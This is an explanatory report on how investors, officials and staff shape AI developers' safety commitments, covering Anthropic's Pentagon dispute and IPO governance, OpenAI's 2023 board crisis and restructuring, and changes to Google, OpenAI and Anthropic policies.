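The law firm that wrote the brief calls the signatories "values-led investors" in a summary published by the legal directory Chambers. The investors argued that the blacklisting threatened anyone who relies on the rule of law when deciding where to invest. They also argued that choosing companies for their principles is a form of association that the First Amendment protects, so punishing a company for those principles harms its investors too.

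Neither the docket nor the summary identifies the signatories as Anthropic shareholders, so the brief doesn't show what Anthropic's own investors wanted. It does suggest that some investors would see a limit as a reason to buy shares, and a developer that dropped the limit could lose those investors.

### Private equity firms

Private equity firms had a large commercial interest in Anthropic during the dispute, but there is no documented case of one asking it to change the two limits. Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Permira were discussing a joint venture with the company to help businesses use Claude, starting with companies the firms owned. The talks had begun several months earlier, before the conflict with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026). One newsletter, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and Blackstone negotiate an AI consulting joint venture*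 (2026), also reported that Blackstone had a $1 billion stake in Anthropic.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hopes to Sell Enterprise Tech to PE Firms’ Clients* relayed a report by The Information that the dispute had temporarily disrupted these talks, though Reuters could not immediately verify that report. One source said that some Blackstone executives thought it risky to announce a deal with Anthropic while the fight continued. Blackstone's chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, is close to Trump. The report doesn't describe any official threatening Blackstone, but a partner that delays a deal because it expects trouble harms the developer even if nobody asked it to wait.

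The firms went ahead with the venture anyway. Anthropic announced it on May 4 with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*). The venture started with $1.5 billion. Anthropic holds a minority stake about as large as those of the leading private equity firms, according to Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026). Other backers include Apollo, General Atlantic and GIC (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman*).

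These firms now have some influence over Anthropic, because they can steer the companies they own towards or away from Claude. They announced the deal while one of the two designations was still in force, which suggests that by May they thought the political risk was acceptable.

### What the blacklisting cost

Investors feared that the dispute could devastate Anthropic's business, and the company did lose some customers. The State Department switched to OpenAI, and defence contractors were dropping Claude within days of Hegseth's announcement, according to an article reposted by Lightsource. At a hearing on March 10, a lawyer for Anthropic said that a financial services company had paused talks over a $50 million contract, ArcaMax reported. More than a hundred business customers had expressed doubts, but these reports do not show how many eventually left.

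The Pentagon contract was small relative to Anthropic's annual revenue. Mathews cited an estimate of about 1 percent. Even that may be too high, because the contract's $200 million was a maximum spread over two years. That averages at most $100 million a year, or about half a percent of the $19 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by early March.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave the court much larger estimates in a declaration quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He said that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work alone were at risk. He thought the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions of dollars", a figure he had adjusted for how likely each customer was to read the government's order as broadly as possible.

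Rao's figures were sworn forecasts, but Anthropic was using them to persuade a judge to act urgently, so it had a reason to emphasise the worst outcomes. They don't contradict Amodei's reassurance to customers days earlier in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei was describing whom the designation legally covered, while Rao was estimating how many customers might leave out of caution.

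Anthropic's run rate, which projects a full year's revenue from recent sales, rose from about $14 billion in February to about $19 billion by March 4. That increase is poor evidence of the refusal's effect, because the blacklisting was only five days old by then. But by the start of June it had reached $47 billion, according to Particle News.

Private investors were not put off either. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, then another $65 billion in late May at a valuation of about $965 billion. The May investors knew about the blacklisting and that the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend part of it. Amazon, which had stayed quiet in March, raised the value of its Anthropic stock in its accounts by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

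Refusing may still have cost Anthropic revenue. If its run rate would have reached $50 billion by June without the dispute, the blacklisting cost it $3 billion a year, even though its revenue more than tripled after February. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would otherwise have grown, so the loss can't be measured. The publicity may also have won it some customers, which further complicates any estimate.

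A shortage of computing power could also have hidden the loss of some customers. Demand for Claude was straining Anthropic's supply, and the company was renting more data centres to keep up. If a bank cancelled and another customer immediately bought the capacity the bank had been using, total revenue would hardly change. But the loss might reduce revenue later, when computing power was easier to get.

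Investors most feared a ban covering all Pentagon contractors, but the effect of such a ban was also never fully tested, because Lin suspended Hegseth's order imposing one on March 26. Most of the growth therefore came while a court was protecting Anthropic from the broadest measure. Without the injunction, more contractors might have dropped Claude entirely.

By the autumn Anthropic was still warning investors about the dispute. Its draft prospectus said the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic said government contracts made up less than 1 percent of its revenue, but that officials' opinions of the company could also affect its commercial customers and partners. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect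 themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence of an actual loss. The published version also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Refusing was also less of a financial risk for Anthropic than it would be for many developers. It had just raised $30 billion, its sales were growing quickly, and the Pentagon provided very little of its revenue. A startup that got $100 million of its $150 million annual revenue from the Pentagon might not survive the same refusal, and its investors would have a much stronger reason to ask it to give way.

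## How can investors change a developer's commitments?

Investors can press a developer to change its commitments through votes, conditions on new money, control of computing power and the threat to sell. They also benefit when employees who own shares turn against a decision that might make those shares worthless. In November 2023, OpenAI's largest investor helped to undo a decision by the company's board, and over the next two years new investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a change in the company's structure. By contrast, nobody has documented an investor forcing Anthropic to change a commitment during its dispute with the Pentagon.

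### Votes and board seats

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve important policies. An investor with more than half the votes can replace the people who made a commitment without arguing about the commitment itself. Investors with smaller stakes often negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain decisions.

Anthropic had an arrangement of this kind before it listed its shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board of seven directors, with four chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and two by common shareholders. Holders of voting preferred shares, the type that venture capital firms usually buy, elected the seventh, Yasmin Razavi. She could not outvote the trust's directors, but she could make some of the company's decisions more expensive. If she opposed certain issues of new stock, such as an employee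 option plan, clauses protecting earlier investors from dilution would apply.

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Investors had no seat on it, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. Investors had no formal power over the board's decisions, even if one lost them their entire investment.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its investors and staff

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Five days later he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, none of whom had a vote.

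The staff could do the most damage. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Microsoft had offered to hire them and already supplied their computing power, so they could have resumed their work there fairly quickly. The directors would have kept control of OpenAI but lost almost all its staff.

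Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. For example, an engineer who expected to sell $2 million of stock that winter might have received nothing if the dismissal stood and the company fell apart. She could have agreed with the board about safety and still signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

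In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that there was "zero support" for calling the letter a cash grab. A former employee who had signed it called this a lie and recalled colleagues discussing how the crisis would affect the share sale. But the same person said that many of them distrusted Altman and still thought the company would die unless he came back. It is hard to separate these motives, since employees would have lost both their work and their wealth if the company had collapsed.

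Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence about why the board dismissed Sam Altman. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal. He said in a 2025 deposition that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026.

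This testimony makes the crisis a less clear example of investors defeating a safety commitment. The directors were reportedly worried about safety, but they were also trying to remove an executive they didn't believe. Microsoft and the staff wanted Altman back, but the testimony contains no evidence that they asked OpenAI to loosen a particular safeguard. Still, the crisis changed who would decide on safeguards later. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the board members and leading researchers most concerned about safety left.

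OpenAI's lawyers also told Bonta that Microsoft had never controlled the company, either through its governance or in the sense used in competition law. That may well be correct, but Microsoft did not need control to put pressure on the board in 2023. Its job offers gave OpenAI's staff a credible way to leave, which the board could not counter.

### Money with conditions attached

After the crisis, new investors wanted more protection. OpenAI was still a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Its operating agreement put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity above any duty to make a profit. In 2024 the company began planning to remove the nonprofit's control and become a public benefit corporation.

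Investors wrote OpenAI's planned restructuring into their funding terms. Those who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. OpenAI could still refuse to restructure, but each round increased the amount of money it could lose by refusing.

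These terms came from bargaining rather than pressure, but they probably changed OpenAI more than any official's threat has changed Anthropic.

OpenAI had serious reasons to agree. Training competitive models costs far more than donors were likely to give, and in December 2024 the company said that investors putting in that much money wanted ordinary shares. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure. If OpenAI fell behind for lack of money, the nonprofit would control a company with little influence over how anyone built advanced AI. The plan would also give the nonprofit a large shareholding to fund charitable work.

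Critics objected most to the change in the directors' duties. Under the old agreement, managers had to put the mission first, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh it against shareholders' returns. Not for Private Gain, a coalition opposed to the plan, identified six protections in the old structure, including the profit caps. It concluded that even OpenAI's revised plan would abolish the caps and put five of the protections at risk. It also pointed out that shareholders, who have money at stake, would take over much of the enforcement from state attorneys general.

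### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block the plan. On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices and months of public criticism, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. SoftBank's finance chief said that, from his company's perspective, "nothing has really changed". If he was right, the investors mainly wanted ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, which the revised plan still gave them.

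OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. The attorneys general also obtained a rule that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

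That rule addresses part of the critics' case, because it restores the old priority in the area where they most wanted it. But someone has to decide which questions are about safety. Releasing a model before testers have finished with it is clearly a safety question, while a usage policy on government surveillance is less obviously one. If the board treated the policy as a commercial matter, the directors could weigh it against the value of the contract.

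Fried doubts the new arrangement. He says that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every foundation director also sits on it, so mostly the same people run the company and are meant to check it. He also thinks future directors could be as unconstrained as those in 2023 and do as much damage. He is less troubled that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the foundation keeps its veto. He thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public.

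The investors therefore got most of what they had bargained for, and officials stopped the company from giving up nonprofit control altogether.

### Computing power and the threat to sell

A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer can slow that developer's work without casting a vote. For example, it might give another customer the chips the developer needs for its next training run. Contracts limit this, but a provider often has some choice over prices, delivery dates and whether to offer more capacity when a contract ends.

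Anthropic depends heavily on its computing suppliers. It has disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a total of roughly $637 billion for the contracts named in the October prospectus. The suppliers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all own shares in Anthropic and sell competing AI products. Another supplier is SpaceXAI, part of the company that Musk runs. No public evidence shows any of them using a computing contract to demand a change in a safety commitment. Having several suppliers also makes Anthropic less vulnerable to any one of them.

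The bills may influence Anthropic even if no supplier asks for anything. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, roughly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. If it held back a new model for three months of extra tests, it would lose sales and still owe the same amount. But it can afford some delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public.

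Investors can also threaten to sell their shares or stay out of the next funding round. This threat works best on a developer that needs money soon. OpenAI needed money in 2024 and 2025, which is partly why investors could attach conditions. But Anthropic found plenty of other investors when 1789 Capital declined to invest.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

The 2023 crisis worried Anthropic's investors and customers too. Many of them asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer reassured people who feared losing their investment, but it might have been less reassuring to someone who wanted the trust to be able to stop the company whatever the consequences.

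On June 1, 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and it published its prospectus on October 26. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock. The four classes in this table determine most of what investors can do.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | How it can end or change |
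|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No end date, but founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on most matters, including the election of the other directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have been members for 90 days |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 percent between them on those matters | New shares do not raise the total above 49.9 percent |
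| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace the directors who can.

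The founders' share was added late to the prospectus. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts and found no such share in the first. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve it. Investors who could object were being asked to give up influence, perhaps because they expected to make a lot of money from the listing.

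A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they can't reach a majority, the vote follows the split among Class A votes. The Class F share carries no right to profits. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, and would still help decide the Class F vote after doing so. Once the Class F share ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at a single election (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)).

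The power to overrule the trust also seems to have moved from investors to the founders and employees. In June, Fried described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of Anthropic's investors end the trust and remove its directors. He thought this made the structure workable, because trustees who feared dismissal would not push investors too far. In early October, loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's agreement, which is not public. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust with the support of employees, who receive a separate class of stock for voting on certain matters.

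This protects the trust from outside shareholders better than the old arrangement did. But in a serious conflict the trustees would probably be trying to restrain the founders, who could then ask employees to help overrule the trustees. Employees who own shares would lose money if the trust halted a profitable product, as OpenAI's staff stood to in 2023. The trust's independence therefore depends on Anthropic's staff caring more about safety than OpenAI's did, which they may.

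### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares in the prospectus that they generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. It also warned them that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. It said the structure could also hinder an unwanted merger, a bid for its shares or the removal of directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

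These warnings help Anthropic if a shareholder sues, because it can reply that it disclosed the risk. They don't require the company to put safety ahead of profit in any particular case. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would delay a model it thought unsafe but would not slow its research while rivals continued. Still, an investor who read the prospectus might reasonably have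 expected less caution from Anthropic than one who heard the speech.

### The November listing

Anthropic and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17.1 percent above the offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

Reports that the company was worth $2 trillion used the opening price and counted employees' stock options and similar awards. At the closing price it was worth about $1.6 trillion without those awards and nearly $1.8 trillion with them.

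CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the sum a record because SpaceX had initially raised $75 billion in June. SpaceX's total later rose to $85.7 billion when its banks used an option to buy more shares. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's banks have a similar option, which would bring its total to $93.5 billion.

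Anthropic itself raised about $79.4 billion in its public offering, according to Hindustan Times. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to a group that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of the company and Google about 13 percent. With about $105 billion in new money, Anthropic should find it easier to turn down an investor who wants a commitment changed, at least for a few years.

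The founders sold a small part of their holdings. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million at the offer price. Each kept around 240 million shares, counting options and other stock awards.

### What public shareholders could force

Even if every holder of Class A shares outside the founding group wanted Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, together they would have only about 39 percent of the general vote. The founders have the rest, with 50.1 percent from their special share and about 11 percent from their own Class A shares. The shares sold in the offering account for only 6 or 7 percent.

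The holders could propose a resolution telling the company to sign, but the founders could defeat it. Even if it passed, the resolution would usually be only advice, because Delaware law leaves business decisions to the board. The founders could also defeat the holders' candidates for the minority of seats that the trust doesn't fill. The holders could not dismiss Amodei, end the trust or force a sale of the company.

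Outside shareholders would have a better chance of winning the seat if the founders split. If three founders backed one candidate, three backed another and one abstained, the Class F vote would follow the Class A vote. Outside shareholders hold more than three-quarters of the Class A vote, so they could then win the seat. The trust's directors would still be a majority, however, so the new director could argue for the clause but not impose it.

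Delaware law generally lets a class of shareholders block a charter change that would damage its rights, but this wouldn't help them change a usage policy. Holders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. At Anthropic's first-day closing price, that was about 20,600 shares. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors' decisions if they were informed, had no personal conflict and made a decision that some sensible people would approve.

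Investors can still sell their shares. If enough of them did, the price would fall and employees' shares would be worth less, so employees might complain to the founders, who do have the votes. Shareholders could also sue if Anthropic had misled them about its policies, but the prospectus makes it hard for them to claim that a costly decision taken for safety surprised them.

None of these defences would stop the founders from dropping the two limits themselves. The structure protects Anthropic's leaders from outside investors, so the security of a commitment depends on the leaders' support for it and the trust's willingness to object.

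### Does profit pressure win in the end?

Some scholars expect profit pressure to wear down these structures over time. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call one way this can happen "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers 10 percent more than the market price for a developer's shares and plans to cut the developer's safety testing. A pension fund with a thousandth of the shares might be willing to give up its gain to save the testing. But the fund's decision will almost certainly not change whether the bid succeeds, so refusing would probably lose it money without saving the testing. If every shareholder thinks this way, the bidder wins, even though most would have voted to keep the testing.

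A Harvard Law Review note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), applied the idea to AI developers and doubted that unusual governance structures would be enough to resist it. OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. Its investors accepted limits on their returns when the company was small, but as it needed more money, later investors had the limits removed. Each change was a condition of the next funding round, so nobody had to win a vote against the mission.

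Fried and Idan Reiter argue that people appointed to protect a company's mission can end up defeating it. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed that independent directors could overrule the parent company to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew an Israeli partner's licence. Several US states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though some of the fall probably had other causes. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

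If Fried and Reiter are right, a trust that never uses its power may last longer than one that does. But trustees who avoid every risky fight would let the company drift from its commitments. Fried says trustees can influence a company's direction as long as they don't push too far. That may work for small decisions, but it would not help much if the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release something catastrophic.

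The best reply to the drift argument is that Anthropic's founders can't lose control in the way Hart and Zingales describe. A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would still have fewer votes than the founders' single share carries. The founders can refuse to sell that share, and the company, as a public benefit corporation, may legally turn down a high price for the sake of its mission. If someone with no commitment to that mission somehow obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

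This protection might lower the company's share price. Axios suggested before the listing that some investors would discount the stock because of its public benefit status, though its strong first day gives little sign of a large discount. Lichtenberg also cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed with more than one class of shares since 1980. They beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But the founders who kept control of those companies were mostly trying to make money, so the result doesn't establish that investors will tolerate a founder who gives up profits for safety.

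Founder control is a weaker defence against drift that begins with the founders. Each founder's holding was worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price, and a founder who gave away 80 percent would still have more than $4 billion. The founders also want Anthropic to stay ahead of its competitors. Mowshowitz found that the core business plan in the prospectus is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A founder who believes that a safer company must lead the field has a reason to loosen a safeguard that slows Anthropic down, even if no shareholder asks for it.

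Anthropic itself acknowledged some of this danger in its prospectus, warning that competitive pressure, the departure of senior staff or very fast growth could pull it away from its mission, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney. As founders leave, more will depend on the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees are well suited to overseeing a company in general but less so to judging the dangers of AI. They choose their own successors, so they could correct this by adding people with more experience of AI safety.

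## Which commitments have changed, and what made others hold?

Since the start of 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each withdrawn a well-known safety commitment. There is no public evidence that an official or investor asked for any of these changes. Competition and the wish for military customers better explain most of them, though politics probably played some part at Google and Anthropic. By contrast, Anthropic kept its two limits under much heavier pressure. At Google, staff protests ended a military contract in 2018 but failed to prevent a far broader one in 2026.

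| Date | Document | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 7, 2018 | Google's AI principles | No single published set of rules | No AI for weapons, for other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI's usage policy | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to harm people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example |
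| February 4, 2025 | Google's AI principles | The bans of 2018 | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with international law and human rights |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's safety framework | "A public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | A few firm commitments, plus "industry-wide recommendations" that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |

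### How to judge what caused a change

Suppose a developer bans police from using its model for facial recognition. In March the interior minister tells the chief executive to remove the ban, and in May the developer removes it. The minister's demand appears to have caused the change, but more evidence could alter that conclusion.

If the developer had deleted the ban before the minister complained, he couldn't have caused the change by complaining. Otherwise, timing proves little on its own. A rewrite usually takes weeks or months, so a ban that disappeared the day after his complaint was probably already due to be removed. Internal documents are much better evidence. An April email asking the lawyers to remove the ban before the minister's next visit would nearly prove that he influenced the decision, while a January draft that already lacked the ban would suggest another cause.

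Comparing the developer with its competitors also helps. If three other developers deleted similar bans that spring without hearing from the minister, they probably all shared another reason, such as a growing market for police software. This comparison can mislead, because rivals may follow a developer that gives in. Finally, if pressure caused the change, the change should match the demand. A minister who complained about facial recognition probably didn't cause a rewrite of the rules on medical advice.

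In the cases below, a cause is documented if records, the developer's own statements or people with direct knowledge connect it to the change. It is plausible if the motive and timing fit but no such evidence connects it to the change. It is unsupported if there is little evidence beyond coincidence, or if better evidence supports another cause. By this standard, government pressure is a documented cause of Anthropic's concessions in the Pentagon talks, and investor pressure is a documented cause of OpenAI's restructuring.

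### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to use machine learning in military intelligence, starting with software that picks out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it under a contract worth an estimated $9 million. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published its pledge to limit its work on AI, according to AP.

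The protest had a documented effect on the contract. Within weeks, Google did roughly what its staff had asked. In March 2026, people familiar with Google's talks with the Pentagon told the New York Times that some officials still hesitated to rely on the company because it had given in to its employees in 2018.

Google never gave up military work entirely. In its 2018 principles, it promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" were also open to interpretation, since Google might have described a system for sorting drone footage as mainly an intelligence tool. But the principles did lead Google to drop its bid later that year for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion.

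The employees' protest changed Google's conduct but did not stop Project Maven, because Palantir took over Google's part. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System to $1.3 billion, and by the time of the Iran war the system included Claude.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed it two days later. The new policy still banned weapons, so the change mainly affected other military uses. For example, the new wording probably allowed a supply officer to use ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries to a base, which the old wording prohibited.

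OpenAI first said the change was part of a rewrite to make the policy clearer and more readable. That is a weak reason for this deletion, because "military and warfare" was already clear. A spokesperson then gave a better reason, which was that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work. It was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement carried by Army Technology, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects.

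OpenAI itself has therefore documented its wish for new customers. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower ban could open up a lucrative defence market.

The claim that officials applied pressure is unsupported. The Pentagon was interested in AI at the time but cautious about buying it. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

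Investor pressure is plausible. Two academics who spoke to The Intercept pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Microsoft could sell more to the military if OpenAI's rules allowed it. But nobody has reported that Microsoft asked for the change, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want military customers.

### Google removes its pledge

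Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance two weeks after President Trump returned to office. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, gave two main reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and democracies should lead its development amid global competition. It concluded that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

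Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quoted Google's new commitment to human oversight and due diligence, which are procedures that almost any project could satisfy. Google also kept a test from its 2018 principles, under which it would proceed with a risky project only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But the 2018 principles also banned some uses, including weapons, whatever the result of that test. They would have required Google to refuse to work on a new missile guidance system even if a government had convincing evidence that it would save lives, whereas the new principles would let Google consider the project.

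Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and co-signed the announcement, later said that nothing about the company's principles had changed, because this weighing had always been fundamental to them. He was right about the weighing, but the bans had changed. In the same interview, he said that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments.

Both the announcement and Hassabis gave the wish to work with governments as a reason. Competition with other developers is also a plausible reason. The Decoder's *Google signals openness to AI defense contracts, dropping previous restrictions* described Google as joining rivals that already worked with defence contractors. ESG Investor's *Investors at War with Tech Firms on AI* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies that had loosened their policies earlier.

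Political pressure is also a plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the new Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons. He said he had no inside information. OpenAI's earlier decision weakens his theory, because it dropped its own military ban a year before Trump returned to office. Google may already have been planning to follow, and the election may have affected only the timing.

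### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's case is harder because two important events coincided. Anthropic published the rewritten version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on February 24, 2026. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the same date for Hegseth's ultimatum.

Anthropic's original 2023 framework relied on conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work falls behind.

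Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new versions of the policy for GovAI, a research organisation. Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause. It also turned its own commitment to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. But it kept every safeguard already in place, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals, against which it would grade itself.

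Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview that it made no sense to promise to stop "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*).

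The claim that the Pentagon caused Anthropic to rewrite its safety pledge is unsupported. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* raised the suspicion, and the timing is striking, but the other evidence points against it. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the rewrite had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, has written that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The Pentagon's demand also concerned what the military could do with Claude, whereas the rewrite concerned when Anthropic should stop training new models.

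The US government may still have had some influence. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, and it cited their failure to do so as a reason for changing course. An administration that opposes regulation can make it harder for a developer to keep a promise. Anthropic's own statement documents this kind of influence, but the influence was not pressure, because nobody threatened a penalty.

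There is also evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic had been preparing for it since at least October 2024, when it widened an exception in the framework. The first version let Anthropic relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The wider version applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore think the promise to pause had always been conditional, and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

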